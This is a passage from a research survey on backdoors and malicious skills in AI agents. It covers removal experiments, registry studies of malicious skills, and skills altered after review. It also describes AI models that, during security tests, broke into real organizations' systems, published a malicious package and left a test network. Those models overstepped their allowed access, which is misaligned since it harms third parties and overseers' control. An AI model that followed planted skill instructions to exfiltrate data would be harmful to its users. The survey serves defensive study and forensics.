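Clean fine-tuning often fails where unlearning succeeds because clean examples rarely activate the backdoor. The same is true of the reward-based training used by Boisvert and colleagues. Unlearning activates a different backdoor and corrects the resulting behaviour. If the two backdoors share part of their mechanism, the correction affects both. The results of Iwahana and colleagues support this explanation. Their fine-tuning on refusals and their unlearning both taught the model to refuse harmful requests, with the same learning rate and number of training passes, but only unlearning included a trigger.

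Enough clean training can still work against a backdoor, as it did on the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues. Training this long probably changes the weights enough to disturb the backdoor even without activating it.

In all these removal experiments, the researchers knew the original trigger and could test whether it still worked. An owner can confirm only that a known backdoor is gone. Partly for this reason, Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved: a defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that the model is clean. Monitoring the agent's tool calls is therefore still worthwhile after attempted removal, because it can catch a blatant malicious call whether or not the removal worked.

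## What has been observed in deployed systems

Experiments with planted backdoors show what an attacker could do, so evidence of actual attacks has to come from packages that strangers published, companies' incident reports, and records from compromised machines.

### Four levels of evidence

Matsuoka sorts the evidence for attacks into four levels.

| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
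| A | Researchers build an attack and measure it under controlled conditions | BadAgent, AgentWorm |
| B | A real product or published model shows a weakness, but nobody has established malice or how common it is | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email extract private data |
| C | Someone confirms a malicious package in circulation, or an attack harms a real system outside a laboratory | Malicious skills in public registries |
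| D | Someone asserts a capability or a motive without a reproducible observation | An untested claim that a developer planted a backdoor |

The levels describe where the evidence comes from, not how dangerous the attack is. For example, AgentWorm is at Level A because the researchers kept it on an isolated network.

Each grade applies to one link in an attack, and under Matsuoka's rule, grades from separate incidents can't be combined to grade the whole chain. Even if several Level C incidents each cover part of a chain, the whole chain reaches Level C only if a single incident goes through every link and the records show what caused it.

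Four real incidents each contained part of the chain of events for large-scale destruction, which runs from a dormant rule to failed recovery.

| Incident | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q coding assistant, July 2025 | An attacker got a destructive instruction to the agent into an official release | A syntax error stopped it from running |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | Malware tried to make installed coding agents search for sensitive files | Nobody had planted a rule in the agents |
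| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Malware copied itself across 796 software packages and could wipe a user's home directory if its other aims failed | No language model took part |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Malware in about 323 packages added start-up commands to coding agents' settings | The commands ran at every start, and ordinary code spread them |

In practice, conditions that help one part of such an attack can undermine another, even though the parts could combine into a catastrophe in theory. For example, a package with millions of downloads attracts investigators, who could find a rule that has to lie dormant for months.

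### 98,380 skills

The best evidence of tampering in circulation comes from skills. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected every skill they could find in two community registries in January 2026, then narrowed the collection in three steps.

| Stage | Skills remaining |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 |
| Showed a warning sign when run | 762 |
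| Confirmed malicious | 157 |

First, software searched the scripts and instructions for 14 patterns, such as code that reads passwords. GPT-5.2 also checked the instructions for manipulation that a fixed search would miss. The researchers then ran each candidate skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its file access and network traffic. Finally, two of the researchers independently reviewed every skill that had done something suspicious, such as sending the fake keys to an outside address. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers agreed that it was.

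One of the confirmed skills handled email and contained an instruction for the agent to copy messages to the attacker without telling the user. Instructions like this were more common than malicious code. Liu and colleagues found 632 separate problems in the 157 skills, 84% of them in the main instruction file.

A single actor published 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54%). Each impersonated a different brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines. Without this actor's skills, the malicious share of the collection falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

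The registries removed or delisted all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. The removals are weak evidence that the researchers' labels were correct, since a registry has little reason to keep a package that security researchers have called malware. Liu and colleagues nonetheless treat them as independent confirmation. Delisting a skill does not remove copies that are already installed.

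### What 0.16% means

The figure is a share of listings and can't be converted into a share of infected agents, because it doesn't account for how often each skill is installed. A later check in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills in the registries as the January snapshot did.

Other counts give very different rates. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, of which reviewers confirmed 400 (about 0.27%) as malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 confirmed cases on ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, and explains that the reviewers didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate from early February 2026 that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender had analysed were malicious.

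These rates differ by a factor of 100, probably in large part because attackers upload skills in bulk. In ClawHavoc, a campaign on ClawHub disclosed that same month, 12 accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from one account. A registry's rate therefore depends on whether a campaign has recently targeted it.

### Would the screening have caught a backdoor?

Like the test runs for MalSkillBench, this screening could easily have missed a skill that activates only in December. If the skill's wording matched none of the patterns, it was among the 94,093 that Liu and colleagues set aside as probably harmless. If it matched one, they tested it in the container for only 60 seconds, usually over three to five uses.

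To estimate how much they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classified 93.2% as skills with dormant triggers that the test hadn't activated, 4.9% as legitimate security tools, and 1.9% as attacks that needed more than one session.

Taken literally, the first figure implies some 3,850 dormant malicious skills, about 25 times the number confirmed. That is hard to believe because it would mean that around 95% of the skills matching a suspicious pattern were malicious, yet the paper's reason for running the skills is that pattern matching can't separate malicious code from ordinary code. Many legitimate scripts also contain conditions that a short test won't meet, such as running only on a company's production server. The 157 confirmed skills are a lower bound, but the review doesn't establish how much higher the true number is.

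At least three of the confirmed skills had triggers. Two stayed inactive until they received a codeword, and a third downloaded its harmful part only outside working hours, on a production machine where it had full administrative rights. These were the closest the study found to an agent backdoor in public circulation. Whether they strictly count as backdoors depends on whether the model or a script checks the condition. The paper reports no case of anyone sending a codeword to a victim.

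### Harmful model files

Attackers have also used Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. According to Matsuoka, the security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models there, including one that gave an outsider control of the user's machine as soon as the user loaded it. Another company, ReversingLabs, later described harmful packages that had got past the site's scanning.

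These attacks relied on code in pickle files, not on backdoors learned in the model's weights. Pickle, a common format for saving Python data, can run code while a file is loading, before the model processes any input. Security software can scan for such code, and a file format that stores only numbers prevents the attack entirely. Neither measure helps against a weight backdoor, because it consists only of numbers.

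### Skills that passed review

In February 2026, researchers at the security company Mitiga published a skill in skills.sh, a large public catalogue, and presented it as a testing tool. They inflated its download count and reputation to make it look trustworthy. Li, Wu and colleagues report in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that the skill sent out a developer's entire codebase within four user interactions and left the audit log empty. The agent only read files and used the network, as it does in normal work.

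The attack was a demonstration in a real catalogue. It shows that a malicious skill could get into the catalogue and look popular, but it does not show that criminals had done the same. The skill also did not need a dormant rule, because it could start copying files once a developer used it.

A test by Air Security in June 2026 came closer to a delayed attack. Its researchers got a skill accepted into a community collection and advertised it on Instagram. The skill's own files were harmless, but they sent the agent to an outside documentation page. The researchers added malicious instructions to that page only after the skill passed review. Li and colleagues report that the skill gave the researchers control of more than 26,000 agents and that every scanner cleared it. The same group found that about one in eight of 142,836 published skills relied on outside instructions that could change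 in this way.

Criminals used a similar delay in a campaign on skills.sh that ran throughout July 2026. They cloned real skills, waited for people to install the copies, and then added code that stole passwords and keys. Zenity (2026) announced on 6 August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. The hosting platforms took down the campaign's skills within twelve hours of being told, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users still had to delete their own copies.

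One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, but The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this figure counts downloads, not separate victims. The number of victims could be much smaller, because Mitiga had shown months earlier that an attacker can inflate the download count in the same catalogue.

If an attacker makes a skill malicious a month after installation, it looks like a sleeper to the victim, but it contained no hidden rule for a scanner to find before the change. The remedy is to pin the skill's version at installation and review every update, including changes to any outside pages the skill uses.

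Tampering with settings has also been found outside laboratories. In June 2026, Mitiga's *AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files* described settings that sent an agent's traffic through an attacker's server and others that bypassed its permission checks. There is less public evidence of attacks on agent memory in deployed systems. Matsuoka cites many experiments but found no documented destructive outbreak in a memory service that people were using.

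### Harmful acts without a backdoor

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organizations during security tests. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six runs and three models. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. When the models had trouble reaching the simulated targets, they found and broke into real systems.

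In one incident, the fictional company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. In another, the instructions mentioned a software package that didn't exist, so the model created a malicious one under that name and published it. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. The package stole credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, and the model used those credentials to gain further access.

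Matsuoka attributes the incidents to the assigned goal, the wrong description of the test and the open connection, though an investigator who saw only the malicious package might well suspect a planted rule. Anthropic's later *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers a fourth incident, judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

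In July 2026, OpenAI's models did something similar on a larger scale. During a test of their hacking ability, they exploited an unknown flaw to leave the test network and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Nobody directed the individual steps, and again there was no backdoor.

Susceptibility to prompt injection is another rival explanation. In US government tests in 2025, agents running on DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out credentials in 37% of applicable trials with injected instructions, compared with an average of 4% for the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 set-ups tested. A high rate like this shows that a model is easily misled, but it is not evidence that its developer planted a backdoor.

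### What an investigator would need

Matsuoka recommends keeping logs where the agent can't alter them. They should record the model version, the prompts, the tool descriptions, each proposed action, whether the harness allowed it, where data went and what happened. After an incident, the investigator should also preserve the model, memory, skills and settings exactly as they were. These records can help the investigator distinguish between the main explanations for the incident, since each leads to different predictions.

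| Possible cause | Most useful records | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | The exact model, including any added weights | The act recurs with empty memory and a clean harness, but not with a clean version of the model |
| Contextual backdoor | Dated copies of memory, skills and settings, with the origin of each entry | The act recurs in a new session with the same files and stops when a particular entry is removed |
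| Prompt injection | Everything the model read in that session | The instruction is in a web page, email or tool result, and nothing had stored it |
| Ordinary malware | The machine's record of programs and connections | A program acted without a request from the model, or started the agent itself |
| The task or its set-up | The assigned goal, the stated limits and the real permissions | The act served the goal, and no planted rule turns up |

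The last explanation is the hardest to confirm, because it depends partly on failing to find another cause. Replaying an incident can also fail to set off a real backdoor, because the replay has to reproduce the date, the permissions and whatever else might be part of the trigger, and because models behave somewhat randomly. If a backdoor fires on one try in ten, ten replays will all miss it about 35% of the time.

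Many owners wouldn't have these records. Mitiga's test left an empty log. Some agents run on the provider's servers, where the user's security software can't monitor their web requests. Two of the organizations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed the intrusions.

### Rare, or hard to see?

Matsuoka found no public case of the complete destructive chain in evidence reviewed through 5 August 2026. Matsuoka also found that no public investigation had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model, which is more relevant to weight backdoors.

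The first finding is narrower than it seems, because the chain requires destruction across many agents. Even a proven backdoor that made one shop's agent favour a certain seller for a year would not meet that requirement.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) offers a partial check. The review identified 284 distinct attacks on agents in 98 sources and classed 19 of the attacks (7%) as backdoors. In 13 cases, the attacker put the trigger's rule in the model's weights, an added set of weights or a template. But the review mixes real incidents with laboratory and theoretical attacks, and its breakdown of the 19 doesn't separate them. Truong-Le and colleagues caution that their counts reflect what researchers write about, not how often attacks happen. They stopped collecting sources in July 2026, so the review can't extend Matsuoka's finding beyond early August.

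The lack of reported cases may mean that such attacks are rare. Criminals have easier options, since a skill that steals passwords benefits them immediately, while a dormant one may be deleted before it is triggered. Most known malicious skills are simple. Liu and colleagues rated only 10 of their 157 as advanced, and Guo and colleagues found that 86% of the 703 they collected from public sources relied on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install.

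The other reading is that backdoors are hard to detect. A well-made one stays inactive during testing, and after it triggers, the owner may blame the damage on an ordinary model mistake. This difficulty also weakens the argument from simple skills, because short test runs and pattern searches are best at finding malware that acts immediately. A collection of malicious skills found with these methods would look unsophisticated even if subtler ones were common.

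The public record isn't enough to tell which reading is right, because nobody has reported testing a large random sample of released models. Matsuoka lists this among the measurements still needed. Suppose a team tested 1,000 randomly chosen models and found no backdoors, using a scanner that catches 88% of them, the rate the *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner achieved on its easiest kind of backdoor. At 95% confidence, up to 0.34% of models could still have a backdoor, or about 3,400 on a site with a million models.
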